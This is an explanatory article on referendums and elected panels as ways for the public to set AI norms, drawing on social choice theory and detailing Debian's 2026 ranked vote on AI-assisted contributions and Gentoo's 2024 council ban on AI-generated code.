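# Referendums and Elected Panels as Ways of Setting Public Norms for AI Systems

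## Two ways of letting the public decide how AI should behave

An AI norm is a rule about how an AI system should behave or how people may use it. Companies, legislatures and communities now write many such rules, and some political theorists and policy writers argue that the public should have a say in them. The two main ways to do this are a referendum, in which everyone concerned votes on a rule directly, and an elected panel, a small group that voters choose to decide the rule for them. This choice is an old one in politics, and much of what scholars know about it comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual opinions into collective decisions.

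### AI norms and who writes them

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wants its models to be polite without telling white lies that flatter users against their own interest, according to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for September 2025 include the principle that AI agents, which take actions on someone's behalf, should keep irreversible actions to a minimum and disclose them. Other norms apply to people, such as the magazine *Noema*'s policy of allowing AI use in certain cases if it is authorized and disclosed. When *Noema* published *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* by the political theorist Landemore in 2026, an editor's note disclosed that she had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to brainstorm and to test some of her claims.

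The rules on white lies and irreversible actions are in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it intends its models to behave. Each rule has an authority level. Users and developers cannot override the hard rules, such as the ban on helping someone make a bomb, but they can override defaults on matters like tone. Anyone putting such a norm to a vote would therefore have to settle its authority level as well as its wording. At present, any OpenAI employee can comment or propose changes, and a group from several departments approves the final text. The company revised the document on August 18, 2026.

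Anthropic's comparable text, *Claude's Constitution*, is in the company's words "the final authority" on its vision for Claude. Its contributors included people inside and outside the company, as well as several Claude models. Landemore says a small internal team wrote it with a handful of outside experts, and points out that the tens of millions of people who talk to Claude had no part in it. The text runs to more than 10,000 words and mostly gives reasons. The Decoder's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's rulebook to explain why values matter* reports that Anthropic now reserves rigid rules for a few absolute prohibitions, because a rule such as always recommending professional help in emotional conversations could teach a model to follow procedure instead of helping. A long document of reasons complicates any plan for a public vote and is easier to leave to a panel, because a ballot question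 needs a text short enough for voters to accept or reject.

Legislatures also set AI norms. California, for example, has a chatbot statute that began as a ballot initiative. Communities that use AI set norms too, such as software projects deciding whether contributors may submit AI-generated code. The public has had little part in setting norms at the US federal level. In the opinion piece *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) describes a voluntary accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026 and a standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plan to fund themselves. She objects that neither resulted from a legislative choice or a public vote.

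### Referendums, panels and binding force

A referendum is a direct vote on a question, open to the whole electorate. A ballot initiative is a referendum that citizens put on the ballot by petition. An elected panel is a small body that voters choose to decide norms on their behalf. A sampled panel is an unelected body or survey group that resembles the population, usually chosen by drawing names at random. Voters can hold an elected panel accountable by replacing it, whereas a sampled panel's claim to speak for the public rests on its resemblance to the public.

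In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a randomly selected panel that would hold considerable power over AI norms, though no such norm yet depends on a panel of this kind. The panel would consist of 100 Americans serving two-year terms. After a three-month briefing, they would choose three model constitutions from a pool submitted by AI companies, research organizations and members of the public. A public submission would need 100,000 signatures. A company that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three constitutions. Because the panel would select texts rather than draft them, the people who wrote the submissions would keep a good deal of influence over the outcome.

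Designers can also combine the procedures. In a ratification, a panel drafts a text and the electorate then accepts or rejects it in a final vote. Landemore would combine local and national citizens' assemblies with referendums where possible, then pass the results to a global assembly.

Any of these procedures can be binding or advisory. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes this difference with the Democracy Levels framework, a scale of how much decision-making power has passed from a single authority to a democratic process. At Level 0, the authority keeps all of it. A company that surveys a million users and then does as it likes has given up less power than one that obeys a vote of a thousand. OpenAI drew on a public consultation for its September 2025 revision, but the public's input is advisory because the company's own staff approve the text. *AI of the People, by the People,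 for the People* (2026) makes the broader criticism that developers ultimately decide what a system does, and that many systems ignore democratic input or offer no way to give it.

### Three decisions before any vote

Even if a company agreed to be bound by a public vote, somebody would have to design the vote, and the design can determine the result. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, identifies three decisions: whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Baum was writing about AI systems that would learn their ethics from society, but the same decisions arise when people vote on a norm.

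His main example for standing is the self-driving car. A car that learns its driving style from its occupants will tend to travel fast, which suits them but leaves bystanders, who have no standing in that design, with the pollution. One study he cites found a 13% difference in energy use per mile depending on how programmers set up the car. Chatbots also affect people who never use them, so a vote on chatbot norms would leave out some of those affected if it were limited to users, the obvious electorate. That electorate would still be large, since OpenAI reported more than a billion monthly ChatGPT users in June 2026, according to Landemore. OpenAI also has special rules for users aged 13 to 17, whom most states would not let vote.

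Public views are hard to measure because people do not hold one settled set of them. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. Data from her car would suggest that she wants speed, while a questionnaire would suggest that she wants to save energy. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount the future. The estimated annual rates ran from −6%, at which later gains count for more than present ones, to infinity, at which later gains count for nothing, and much of the spread seems to come from the method of measurement. Measures of people's views on AI norms could easily conflict in a similar way, since a user might rate flattering answers highly and still vote for a rule against flattery. Landemore favors having AI models interview people and summarize their answers as a fast first step, but she acknowledges that this introduces a distortion of its own. *The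 Economist* compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's.

In discussing aggregation, Baum recalls Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the Twitter users who talked to it. A small group talked to it constantly and taught it obscenities. The design in effect gave every message a vote, and Baum thinks one vote per person might have worked better. Electing a panel also requires deciding how to group voters, which a single referendum can avoid. District lines can change who wins a seat, and the United States Senate gives every state two members whatever its population, which protects small states but makes votes unequal.

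Baum argues that designers must make these decisions at the start. A vote cannot settle who may take part in it; American women first gained the vote when men voted to extend it to them. He concludes that asking the public leaves designers with much more ethical judgment to exercise than they might hope, and that the fairness argument, that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, only weakly supports building AI this way. In a reply of sorts, Landemore notes that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected them instead of declaring them void. This shows that a flawed starting point need not ruin a procedure for good, but it doesn't help designers choose one. Her reply also assumes that the people left out will later get a chance to object.

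Developers make these decisions even when nobody holds a vote. In a common training method, human raters judge a model's answers, and the developer combines their judgments into one scoring function that represents human preference in general. Halpern (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, places this within social choice theory, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that such training already implements a voting rule, often unintentionally. With a written constitution, someone still has to decide whose principles to include and what happens when they conflict.

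### What majority rule guarantees when there are two options

Once a community has settled who votes and how, the simplest case is a yes-or-no question, and here theory gives a clear answer. Suppose 100 members vote on the norm "disclose AI assistance". Write each yes as 1 and each no as −1. Majority rule adds up the votes and returns yes if the sum is positive, no if it is negative, and a tie if it is zero. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May identified four conditions that, taken together, only this rule satisfies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives them as follows:

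- Universal domain: the rule returns a result for every possible combination of votes.
- Anonymity: if two members exchange votes, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: if every member switches sides, the result switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: if some members move toward an option and nobody moves away from it, the result cannot move against that option, and a tie breaks in its favor.

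May's theorem has a short proof. Because of anonymity, only the number of votes on each side matters. If the vote is split 50 to 50 and everyone switches sides, the numbers are unchanged, so the result must stay the same. By neutrality it must also reverse, and only a tie meets both requirements. If one voter in an even split moves from no to yes, positive responsiveness turns the tie into a yes, and no further move toward yes can undo it. The same argument with yes and no swapped covers majorities for no, and a slight variation covers an odd number of voters.

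The conditions also show what a community gives up when it chooses another rule. Weighted votes break anonymity. Requiring two thirds of the votes for a new norm breaks neutrality, since 34 members out of 100 can keep the old norm while its opponents need 67 to change it. A quorum, the minimum turnout or support that a vote needs to count, can also favor the existing norm. A community may have good reasons to favor the existing norm, just as criminal courts presume innocence, but it should know that its rule does so.

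May's conditions treat every vote alike, including votes from people who hardly care. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, whose work the encyclopedia summarizes, showed that when some voters have more at stake than others, weighting each vote by the voter's stake maximizes total benefit. The writer Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, thinks that voting on the values of AI models would override minorities. He compares it to a town that is 80% Catholic voting on whether its Muslim minority may build a mosque, where the mosque would probably lose. He also expects that a model matching the median American would be unsure about evolution. He accepts democratic control over some matters, such as dangerous weapons, so his objection is mainly to which questions are put to a vote, and May's theorem does not cover that.

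Majority rule runs into difficulties when there are more than two options. Suppose a community can ban AI tools, allow them with disclosure, or allow them freely. One third of its members rank the options in that order. Another third prefer disclosure, then free use, then a ban, and the remaining third prefer free use, then a ban, then disclosure. Two thirds prefer a ban to disclosure, two thirds prefer disclosure to free use, and two thirds prefer free use to a ban. Whichever option the community adopts, a majority would rather have another one. *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* (2006) extends May's conditions to many options to support plurality rule, under which the option with the most votes wins. But if each voter marks only one option, the ballots don't show whether a majority would have preferred another option to the winner.

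Referendums handle linked norms poorly, even when each norm is a yes-or-no question. Voters might approve "always be warm" and "never tell a white lie" on separate ballots, which would leave a model without guidance when someone shows it a bad poem and hopes for praise. The Model Spec includes a resolution to this conflict, but separate ballots would not provide one unless someone added a question about how the two norms fit together.

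### Consistency and legitimacy

People who want a public procedure to give consistent results can mean different things by "consistent". In the strict sense, norms are consistent if they can all be followed together, which is what OpenAI means when it aims for rules "fully consistent with one another". In a cycle, like the one among the three policies on AI tools, each policy is workable by itself, but majority preferences go round in a circle, so there is no winner. Norms can also be unstable over time, as when a community adopts a workable norm one year and repeals it the next. OpenAI says it wants to keep revising its document without producing "an unstable moving target". Finally, there may be a gap between panel and public, where a panel adopts norms that fit together and last for years but most of the public disagrees with them.

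In theory, the two procedures have opposite weaknesses. When the public votes directly on each norm, the majority of those who vote decides, but nobody is responsible for making the norms consistent. Members of an elected panel can negotiate over the whole text and remove its conflicts, but in doing so they may depart from what voters want.

Legitimacy also has two senses. Normative legitimacy is a procedure's right to have its decisions accepted, and Baum's argument from fairness is about that right. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a procedure has the right, which researchers can study with surveys and experiments. Rose (2026) addresses perceived legitimacy in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, reporting that nearly 8 in 10 Americans think it urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation, while trust in the federal government and in technology executives has collapsed.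 The two kinds of legitimacy can differ, since people may distrust a fair procedure or approve of a company consultation that changes nothing. Support for regulation also doesn't show which procedure people would prefer. Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI even if they slowed development, but this result leaves open whether people would rather vote on the standards or elect someone to write them.

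AI companies have so far tried other forms of public input. Landemore lists Anthropic's work with about 1,000 Americans on principles for a model, an OpenAI program (which she advised) that funded ten teams to prototype ways of consulting the public, and online discussions that Meta held with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries about harassment in virtual reality. None of these had an elected body, and no AI company is known to let the public elect a panel with power over its norms. Evidence on elected panels therefore has to come partly from software projects with elected councils and from Chile, which twice elected a body to draft its constitution.

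## Debian's 2026 vote on AI tools, a referendum with nine options

Debian is a volunteer project that produces a free operating system based on Linux. Its voting members, the Debian developers, settle nontechnical questions by referendum, which the project calls a general resolution. From August 15 to 28, 2026, they voted on whether contributors may use AI tools in their work. Voters ranked eight rival texts and "None of the above" in order of preference. Because Debian publishes the result for every pair of options, anyone can check whether a cycle occurred.

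Debian has no elected panel for such questions. Developers elect a project leader every year. Under Debian's constitution (2022), the leader and the Technical Committee together choose the committee's members, up to eight in total, and the committee handles technical policy. The developers as a whole decide on position statements and other nontechnical policies.

### Earlier attempts

When Gentoo, another Linux distribution, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024, some Debian contributors wanted a policy too. According to LWN's *Debian dismisses AI-contributions policy*, Ansgar Burchardt replied that AI was "just another tool" and that Debian doesn't ban human contributions over worries about quality. Charles Plessy said he would probably support a resolution against using commercial AI to package software. Debian did not adopt a policy.

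The next attempt concerned the software Debian distributes rather than how its members write it. In April 2025 the developer Mo Zhou proposed a rule on AI models whose makers release them under a free license but withhold the training data or the training program. Under his text, recorded in Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), such models would fail the project's free software guidelines and stay out of the main section of its archive. Eight developers sponsored the proposal, but Zhou withdrew it in May. His text was ready but his opponents' texts were not, and he explained in *Re: General Resolution* (Zhou, 2025) that he did not want to leave them so little time to write. If he had gone ahead, developers might have had to choose between his rule and no rule.

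Hartman (2025), in *Withdrawing my option*, then withdrew a rival text, which already had too few sponsors, to make an accidental vote less likely. Allbery (2025), in *Re: withdrawing Proposal A*, agreed with Zhou's decision and remarked that people often don't engage or voice new opinions until someone formally proposes a resolution.

The debate about contributions resumed in February 2026, when Nussbaum (2026) circulated *GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions*, a draft that would allow AI-assisted work under seven conditions. He had borrowed parts of it from the policies of other software organizations and used AI tools to improve it. The seventh condition, which bars contributors from giving confidential material to AI services, came from one of these tools. Another participant objected in *Re: GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026) that the draft played down the unethical conduct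 of AI companies, and urged Debian to take a clear stand against generative AI. The discussion continued into March and ended without a vote.

Matthias Geiger pushed Debian toward a decision on July 22 by proposing a ban on AI-assisted contributions. Two days later, Nussbaum submitted a revised version of his own text (Linuxiac, *Debian Developers Debate Ban on AI-Assisted Contributions*, 2026). Any developer with five sponsors can add an option during the discussion, and there were eight options when it closed on August 13.

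### Eight texts and a default

The table summarizes the texts in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026). They deal with large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, or with generative AI more broadly. None would have stopped Debian from packaging software that people outside the project had written with AI.

| Option | Proposer | Main content | Disclosure of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
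| 1 | Matthias Geiger | Amend the Social Contract to ban direct contributions written with AI assistance | Not applicable |
| 2 | Lucas Nussbaum | Allow AI-assisted contributions on six conditions | Contributors "should" disclose substantial use |
| 3 | Ian Jackson | Ask contributors to avoid LLMs, ban them from messages to people, and let maintainers refuse AI-assisted work | Contributors must disclose any use |
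| 4 | Pierre-Elliott Bécue | Accept AI-assisted work on Debian's own projects and make submitters responsible for it | Contributors "should" mark such work |
| 5 | Marc Haber | Neither endorse nor prohibit AI, and apply existing standards to all work | Encouraged |
| 6 | Tobias Frost | Encourage contributors to avoid AI where practical, without a ban | Encouraged |
| 7 | Gard Spreemann | Ban AI output from direct contributions, but allow AI as an aid | Not addressed |
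| 8 | Holger Levsen | Condemn LLM use because of its effect on the climate, without a ban | Appreciated |
| 9 | None | "None of the above" | None |

Options 1 and 7 both contain a ban, but under option 7 a developer could still ask a model to explain or criticize code, as long as none of the model's output went into the contribution. Option 1 would have banned that assistance too. Geiger's reasons included unclear copyright, unreliable output, the strain on volunteer reviewers and the conduct of AI companies, whose data collection had overloaded Debian's servers. He conceded that enforcement would depend largely on good faith.

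Option 1 also needed a larger majority because it proposed changing the Social Contract, one of Debian's two Foundation Documents, which developers can change only by a majority of 3 to 1. Jackson's option 3 would have supplemented the code of conduct and needed only a simple majority, which made it more likely to pass, according to a voter's post on the blog grep.be, *Programming and GR 2026 002* (2026). Jackson therefore accepted a less permanent rule in return for a better chance of passing it.

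Under Option 5, contributors must understand, review and test AI output before they use it. They should also keep secrets out of outside AI services unless they have explicit permission, and discuss large automated changes in advance. The option leaves open whether anyone holds copyright in AI output.

"None of the above" was the default option. If it had won, Debian would still have had no policy. Under Debian's constitution, the options a voter ranks above it count as acceptable to that voter, and those below it count as unacceptable.

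### From rankings to a winner

Voters may rank options equally, and any option they leave out counts as lower than all those they rank. Hertzog (2026) published his ranking in *Debian's General Resolution on AI and LLM*, with options 2 and 4 at the top, then 6 and 8, then 5, then "None of the above", and finally 7, 1 and 3. His ballot added one vote to the count for each pair of options on which he had a preference, such as option 2 over option 5 and option 5 over "None of the above".

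The Project Secretary first checks the quorum. The constitution sets it at 3*Q*, where *Q* is half the square root of the number of developers. The results page lists about 1,045 developers, which gives a quorum of 48.49. Debian's published count (2026) contains 425 votes, so turnout was about 41%.

To meet the quorum in this vote, an option needed at least 49 voters to rank it above "None of the above". Opponents therefore couldn't help an option pass by voting against it, as they can under a turnout quorum. The other eight options all met the requirement.

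Next, each option has to beat "None of the above" by its required majority. The full ban needed a supermajority, or 301 of the 401 voters who expressed a preference between the two. It lost 144 to 257, so it would have failed even under a simple majority. Option 3 also lost, 176 to 230. The secretary removed both, which left six policies and the default.

The secretary then compares every pair of remaining options. The next table lists all nine options, including the two eliminated ones, in order of their results. Each cell gives the number of voters who preferred the row's option, then the number who preferred the column's.

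| | 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 7 | None | 3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 203–148 | 210–130 | 232–115 | 244–154 | 251–139 | 281–126 | 272–127 | 287–115 |
| **2** | | 178–173 | 181–136 | 229–162 | 238–149 | 267–139 | 257–125 | 273–111 |
| **6** | | | 189–164 | 225–155 | 236–133 | 276–133 | 260–118 | 277–108 |
| **4** | | | | 228–164 | 238–150 | 259–146 | 259–133 | 274–118 |
| **8** | | | | | 179–148 | 225–176 | 203–124 | 232–92 |
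| **7** | | | | | | 213–192 | 193–132 | 230–95 |
| **None** | | | | | | | 230–176 | 257–144 |
| **3** | | | | | | | | 213–88 |

Option 5 beat every other option head to head, which made it the Condorcet winner, so no further counting was needed. Its closest contest was against option 2, which it won by 203 to 148. The other 74 voters had no preference between the two or ranked neither, so fewer than half of all voters preferred option 5 to option 2. Option 2 would have won that contest if 28 voters had switched to it from option 5.

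A Condorcet winner need not be many voters' first choice. Hertzog ranked option 5 below four others, but above having no policy and above either ban. The table of pairs does not show how many voters ranked each option first.

The ranked ballot also changed how the proposers behaved. Nussbaum sponsored options 5 and 6, both rivals of his own text, and Geiger sponsored options 3 and 8. If voters could have marked only one option, sponsoring a similar text could have split the proposer's own support. The grep.be post questioned why the proposers of options 2 and 4 had not merged them, but under Debian's rules keeping both did little harm beyond giving voters more to read. The post also called the ballot "convoluted", because its author had to read and compare eight texts that each seemed partly right and partly wrong.

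### Cycles and the Schulze method

The later steps of Debian's count handle votes in which no option beats all the others. This can happen with only three developers. Suppose the first prefers a ban, then disclosure, then a neutral policy. The second prefers disclosure, then neutrality, then a ban, and the third prefers neutrality, then a ban, then disclosure. Each policy then loses to another by two votes to one. Scholars call this a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician who described the problem in 1785.

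In a cycle, whoever sets the order of voting can choose the result, because the policy that enters last always wins. If the group first votes between a ban and disclosure, the ban wins, then loses to neutrality in the second round. If it starts with disclosure and neutrality, the ban wins in the end, and if it starts with neutrality and the ban, disclosure wins. This is called agenda power, and using it doesn't require changing anyone's vote or breaking any rule.

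Debian resolves cycles with a version of the Schulze method, which Markus Schulze devised in 1997. The secretary first finds the leading options, called the Schwartz set. An option is left out of the set if another option beats it, directly or through a chain of wins, and it does not beat that option in either way. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only option in the set. If options in the set beat one another, the secretary discards the weakest of those defeats, the one with the fewest votes on the winning side, and works out the set again.

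For example, suppose that nine developers vote on three policies and all rank the default option last. Four prefer a ban, then disclosure, then neutrality. Three prefer disclosure, then neutrality, then a ban. Two prefer neutrality, then a ban, then disclosure. A ban beats disclosure by 6 to 3, disclosure beats neutrality by 7 to 2, and neutrality beats a ban by 5 to 4. These results form a cycle, so the secretary discards the one with the weakest majority, neutrality's win over the ban. The ban then wins because no other option beats it, even though five of the nine voters preferred neutrality to a ban.

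With only three voters, all three defeats are equally weak, so the secretary discards them together. No defeats then remain, and the project leader picks the winner with a casting vote. Debian's method therefore always produces a result, even in a perfect tie.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no better rule could avoid this kind of trouble entirely. Suppose there are at least two voters and at least three options, and a rule turns the voters' rankings into one collective ranking. Arrow asked for these properties:

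- Universal domain: as in May's theorem, but with rankings in place of yes-or-no votes.
- Transitivity: if the collective ranking puts A at least level with B, and B at least level with C, it puts A at least level with C, so there are no cycles.
- Unanimity: if every voter ranks A above B, so does the collective ranking.
- Independence: the collective order of A and B depends only on how voters rank A against B, not on their views of other options.
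- No dictator: there is no single voter whose strict preferences always prevail.

Arrow's theorem states that no rule has all five. The proof shows that any rule with the first four has a dictator. A group of voters is decisive if, whenever all its members rank one option above another, the collective ranking does too, regardless of how everyone else ranks them. By unanimity, the whole electorate is decisive.

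If a group prevails on just one pair of options when everyone outside it takes the opposite view, it is decisive on all pairs. Suppose the group prevails on A over B, its members rank A above B above C, and everyone else ranks B above both A and C. The collective ranking puts A above B by assumption and B above C by unanimity, so it must put A above C. The outsiders could rank A and C either way, so by independence the group always prevails on A over C. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs.

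Any decisive group of two or more voters can be split into two parts. Suppose the first part ranks the options A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and everyone outside the group ranks them C, A, B, as in the Condorcet cycle. Both parts put B above C, so the collective ranking does too. If the collective ranking also puts A above C, the first part has prevailed against everyone else and is decisive. If it doesn't, it must put B above A, which only the second part wanted, so the second part is decisive. Either way, a smaller group is decisive, and repeating the split eventually leaves one voter, the dictator.

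Debian's method does not satisfy independence, so removing a losing option can change which of the others wins. In the example with nine voters, a ban wins when all three policies are on the ballot. If somebody withdraws the disclosure text, neutrality beats the ban by 5 to 4, although nobody has changed their mind about either.

The theorem holds for any group of two or more voters, so it applies to a panel of nine choosing among three drafts as well as to 1,045 developers. Handing the decision to a panel therefore does not remove the problem, though panel members may find it easier to negotiate a compromise or agree on which drafts deserve a vote.

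Arrow's theorem shows that trouble is possible under some combination of preferences, but not how often to expect it. None arose in August 2026. The option in the row won all 36 contests in the table of results, including those involving the two eliminated options. The full order is 5, 2, 6, 4, 8, 7, "None of the above", 3, 1, and there is no cycle. One likely reason is that the texts lie roughly on a scale from prohibition to acceptance. If all voters rank options by how close each is to their own position on such a scale, majority preferences don't form a cycle.

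### What separate yes-or-no votes might have adopted

Option 5 was the Condorcet winner, meaning it beat every other option head to head, so it would have won a series of head-to-head votes between the texts in any order. Separate yes-or-no votes would have compared each text only with having no policy. Options 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 all beat "None of the above", so all six would have passed if people had voted as they ranked.

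These options could not all have been adopted together. Options 6, 7 and 8 are all critical of AI, but only option 7 forbids anything. Option 6 encourages contributors to avoid generative AI "where practical" and leaves the decision to them. Option 8 repeats much of this wording and is, by its own description, "just a position statement". A contributor who never used AI would comply with all six texts, but a maintainer who received an AI-written patch would have to refuse it under option 7 and could accept it under any of the other five. Options 2 and 5 also conflict, because option 2 makes disclosure a condition and option 5 makes it explicitly voluntary. Option 5 conflicts more mildly with options 6 and 8, since a project can hardly declare itself neutral about AI while advising against it, though its members could obey both statements.

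Of the 425 voters, 281 ranked option 5 above "None of the above" and 213 ranked option 7 above it. At least 69 people must therefore have found both acceptable, even though the two options represent the sharpest conflict in the vote, with one letting AI output in and the other keeping it out. Someone may reasonably prefer either clear policy to continued uncertainty, and a ranked ballot lets that person also show which policy they like better.

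Whoever set the agenda could have had considerable power over the result. The same rankings suggest that option 7 would have passed by 213 to 192 if it had been the only proposal. Debian would then have banned AI output even though voters preferred option 5 to the ban by 251 to 139. Debian avoided this because rival texts were easy to add and the count compared them. A later vote could also have replaced option 7 with option 5, if someone had proposed it and the new text had repealed the old one. Debian's policy would then have been unstable, though not contradictory.

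These figures cannot establish how separate votes would have gone. Ranking a text above "None of the above" on a crowded ballot is not quite the same as voting yes when it stands alone. Once one text had passed, voters would have judged the next against the new policy, and turnout could have changed. Voters also had a reason to rank options tactically, because an option that loses to "None of the above" is eliminated. Some supporters of option 5 may have ranked option 7, the ban on AI output, below "None of the above" to eliminate it, in which case the ban had more real support than the count shows. Other tactics could have inflated the count. Option 7 would have failed if 11 voters had switched sides, while options 2, 4, 5 and 6 each beat "None of the above" by more than 100 votes.

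### Disclosure, departures and what came next

Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* correctly describes the outcome, but the vote does not show that most developers oppose a disclosure rule. Required disclosure was on the ballot only as part of larger packages, combined with permission to use AI in options 2 and 4 and with strong discouragement of its use in option 3. Hertzog preferred options 2 and 4 to the winner partly because they acknowledged concerns about AI, a reason unrelated to disclosure. Other voters may have rejected option 2 over its licensing terms. Since 267 voters found option 2 acceptable and 259 found option 4 acceptable, a separate disclosure rule might well have passed.

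Even the packages were less clear about disclosure than they looked. Nussbaum's AI-assisted comparison of the ballot texts, *Debian General Resolution* (2026), lists disclosure as required under options 2, 3 and 4, but only option 3 uses "must". Options 2 and 4 say that contributors "should" disclose, and Debian's constitution defines "should" in its own text as not binding. Option 2 also calls disclosure a condition, so both readings are possible.

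Choosing among complete texts gave Debian a policy whose parts fit together, because one person had drafted it as a whole and sponsors could object to amendments. But voters had to accept or reject those parts as a package. Someone who wanted both Haber's neutral tone and mandatory disclosure could not vote for that combination unless a developer found five sponsors and added a ninth text.

At least one member left Debian over the result. Antoine Le Gonidec had sponsored options 1, 3, 7 and 8, all critical of AI. He asked to retire the morning after voting closed, and Debian approved his request the same day, according to its membership record, *Antoine Le Gonidec* (2026). In a statement quoted in *Debian AI Vote has Divided the Community* (Prakash, 2026), Le Gonidec said he was no longer willing "to be seen as a part of Debian" under the new rules and compared the project's neutrality to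 collaboration with fascism. Clubic's *Debian autorise l'IA dans son code Linux* mentions another contributor who announced his departure.

Debian would probably have lost some contributors under a different result too. Before the count, Hertzog wrote that some developers would likely stop contributing under a ban and that others would leave if Debian accepted AI. He valued the secret ballot because it let people vote as they believed, and he had hesitated to publish his own views for fear of straining friendships. Debian also publishes the anonymous ballots, so the losing side can verify the count. Verification addresses suspicion of fraud, but it could hardly satisfy someone like Le Gonidec, who objected to the policy itself.

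Slashdot's *Debian Decides* quotes Haber, whose text had won, as regretting the loss of contributors, calling the resolution a "mess" and suggesting that Debian return to the question in about two years. Another developer worried about how to accommodate the "very large minority" who had wanted to ban or discourage AI. As a rough measure of that minority, the table shows that 154 of the 425 voters (36%) preferred option 8 to the winner, and 115 preferred the full ban. Joey Hess, who had left Debian twelve years earlier, wrote on joeyh.name that he feared AI tools would remove any incentive to simplify the project's laborious procedures, but he respected that Debian faced a choice that might have no right answer.

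The policy may not last long in its present form. Option 5 describes Debian's position at the time of the vote, which it says may evolve without another resolution. Practice has already changed. In September the cloud company Scaleway began paying for a service that gives Debian contributors free access to AI models for packaging, bug fixes and documentation (Phoronix, *Debian Inference Portal Launches To Provide Free AI/LLM Inferencing To Debian Developers*). None of the eight texts had included the question of whether developers wanted such a service.

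## Gentoo's elected council and its 2024 ban on AI-generated contributions

Gentoo, the Linux distribution whose ban prompted Debian's first debate about AI-generated work, leaves such questions to an elected panel. Its governance document, *GLEP 39*, gives "global issues" to a council that all Gentoo developers elect once a year. Council members and their proxies must be developers, and the council must hold an open meeting at least once a month. It has seven seats, a number that developers agreed on by acclamation for the first election. Developers accepted the plan for the council by direct vote in June 2005, according to *Gentoo metastructure* (Goodyear and McCreesh, 2005).

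### From proposal to ban

On February 27, 2024, council member Michał Górny asked the developers' mailing list to support a complete ban on contributions made with ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and similar tools (Górny, 2024, *RFC*). He argued that AI companies had trained their models on huge amounts of copyrighted material, so the output might include code that Gentoo could not legally use. He also argued that the models were good at producing plausible nonsense, and that Gentoo couldn't rely on every contributor to catch it. Finally, he objected to the AI industry's energy use and blamed the industry for layoffs and spam.

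Within four hours, three more council members, Andreas Hüttel, Sam James and Ulrich Mueller, had backed him, making a majority of the seven. By March 1, 17 of the 19 people who had written in the thread supported a ban. One of them, Arthur Zamarin, had spent a long time teaching a model to write ebuilds, the scripts that tell Gentoo how to build a package. For one type of package, the model's output was about as good as the standard template. For the others, it produced garbage, including a processor architecture that Gentoo doesn't have.

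Rich Freeman thought the existing rules were enough. Contributors already certify that they have the right to submit their work, and they are responsible for its quality whether they copy it from a chatbot or a website. He wanted Gentoo to avoid taking an ethical stand, because a project that drives away the 10% who disagree on each question will eventually have nobody left. Matt Jolly, who was recovering from a repetitive strain injury, wrote that a ban would reduce his ability to contribute, while people who abused the tools would ignore it. He suggested guidelines instead, such as not submitting AI code one doesn't understand. Eli Schwartz replied that a rule for people acting in good faith would still reduce the number of poor contributions developers had to sift through.

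On March 5, Johnson (2024) agreed in *RFC* that Gentoo should address the concerns but opposed an outright ban. He disclosed that he worked for a company that rents out computing power for AI. Four days later, Górny (2024) conceded in *RFC* that nobody could reliably detect AI-generated contributions.

The council discussed the matter on March 10 but postponed a decision. The mailing list had not produced a specific motion, and the Gentoo Council (2024) noted that its members did not agree enough to vote on one. They sent the question back to the list, where it became a two-sentence motion. On April 14 the council passed the motion 6 to 0, with one member absent and Zamarin voting as a proxy (Gentoo Council, 2024). Górny (2024) announced in *AI policy approved* that the council had approved the list's original wording.

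The motion forbids contributing any content "created with the assistance of Natural Language Processing artificial intelligence tools", but it "can be revisited" if someone makes a case for a tool free of copyright, ethical and quality concerns. Several members said they did not intend the ban to be permanent, at least in its current form. The Gentoo Council's *AI policy* (2024) limits the ban to Gentoo's own work, so developers may still package AI software and programs that outsiders wrote with AI.

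The word "assistance" makes the ban broad, closer to Debian's option 1, which also ruled out using AI as an aid, than to option 7, which ruled out only AI output. Mueller had asked on the list whether translation tools such as DeepL would be allowed, but the motion does not address this. James said for the record that the email behind the motion was aimed at tools like ChatGPT and Copilot and would not block more specific uses of machine learning, but his remark is not part of the rule. heise's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code* quotes a forum user who asked about using AI to look for bugs and security holes, which the motion also leaves unclear.

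The ban was still in force in late 2026. Gloor's *Which Linux distros have banned AI code?* (2026), last checked on November 30, lists Gentoo among seven Linux distributions with such bans. The Gentoo Council (2026) had no AI item on its agenda in March. Elektroniktidningen's *AI-kritisk Linuxdistribution lämnar Github* reports that Gentoo had meanwhile begun moving its code from GitHub to Codeberg, a nonprofit host in Berlin, because it felt that GitHub was pushing it to use Copilot.

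### Gentoo and Debian compared

Gentoo's council took 47 days from Górny's first email to the vote, while Debian took 37 days from Geiger's proposal to the close of voting, even though people often expect a small panel to act faster than a whole electorate. The comparison depends on the starting point, since Debian had already spent weeks on Nussbaum's draft in February, about six months before its vote ended. Gentoo's council could have finished in 12 days if it had had a motion ready for its March meeting.

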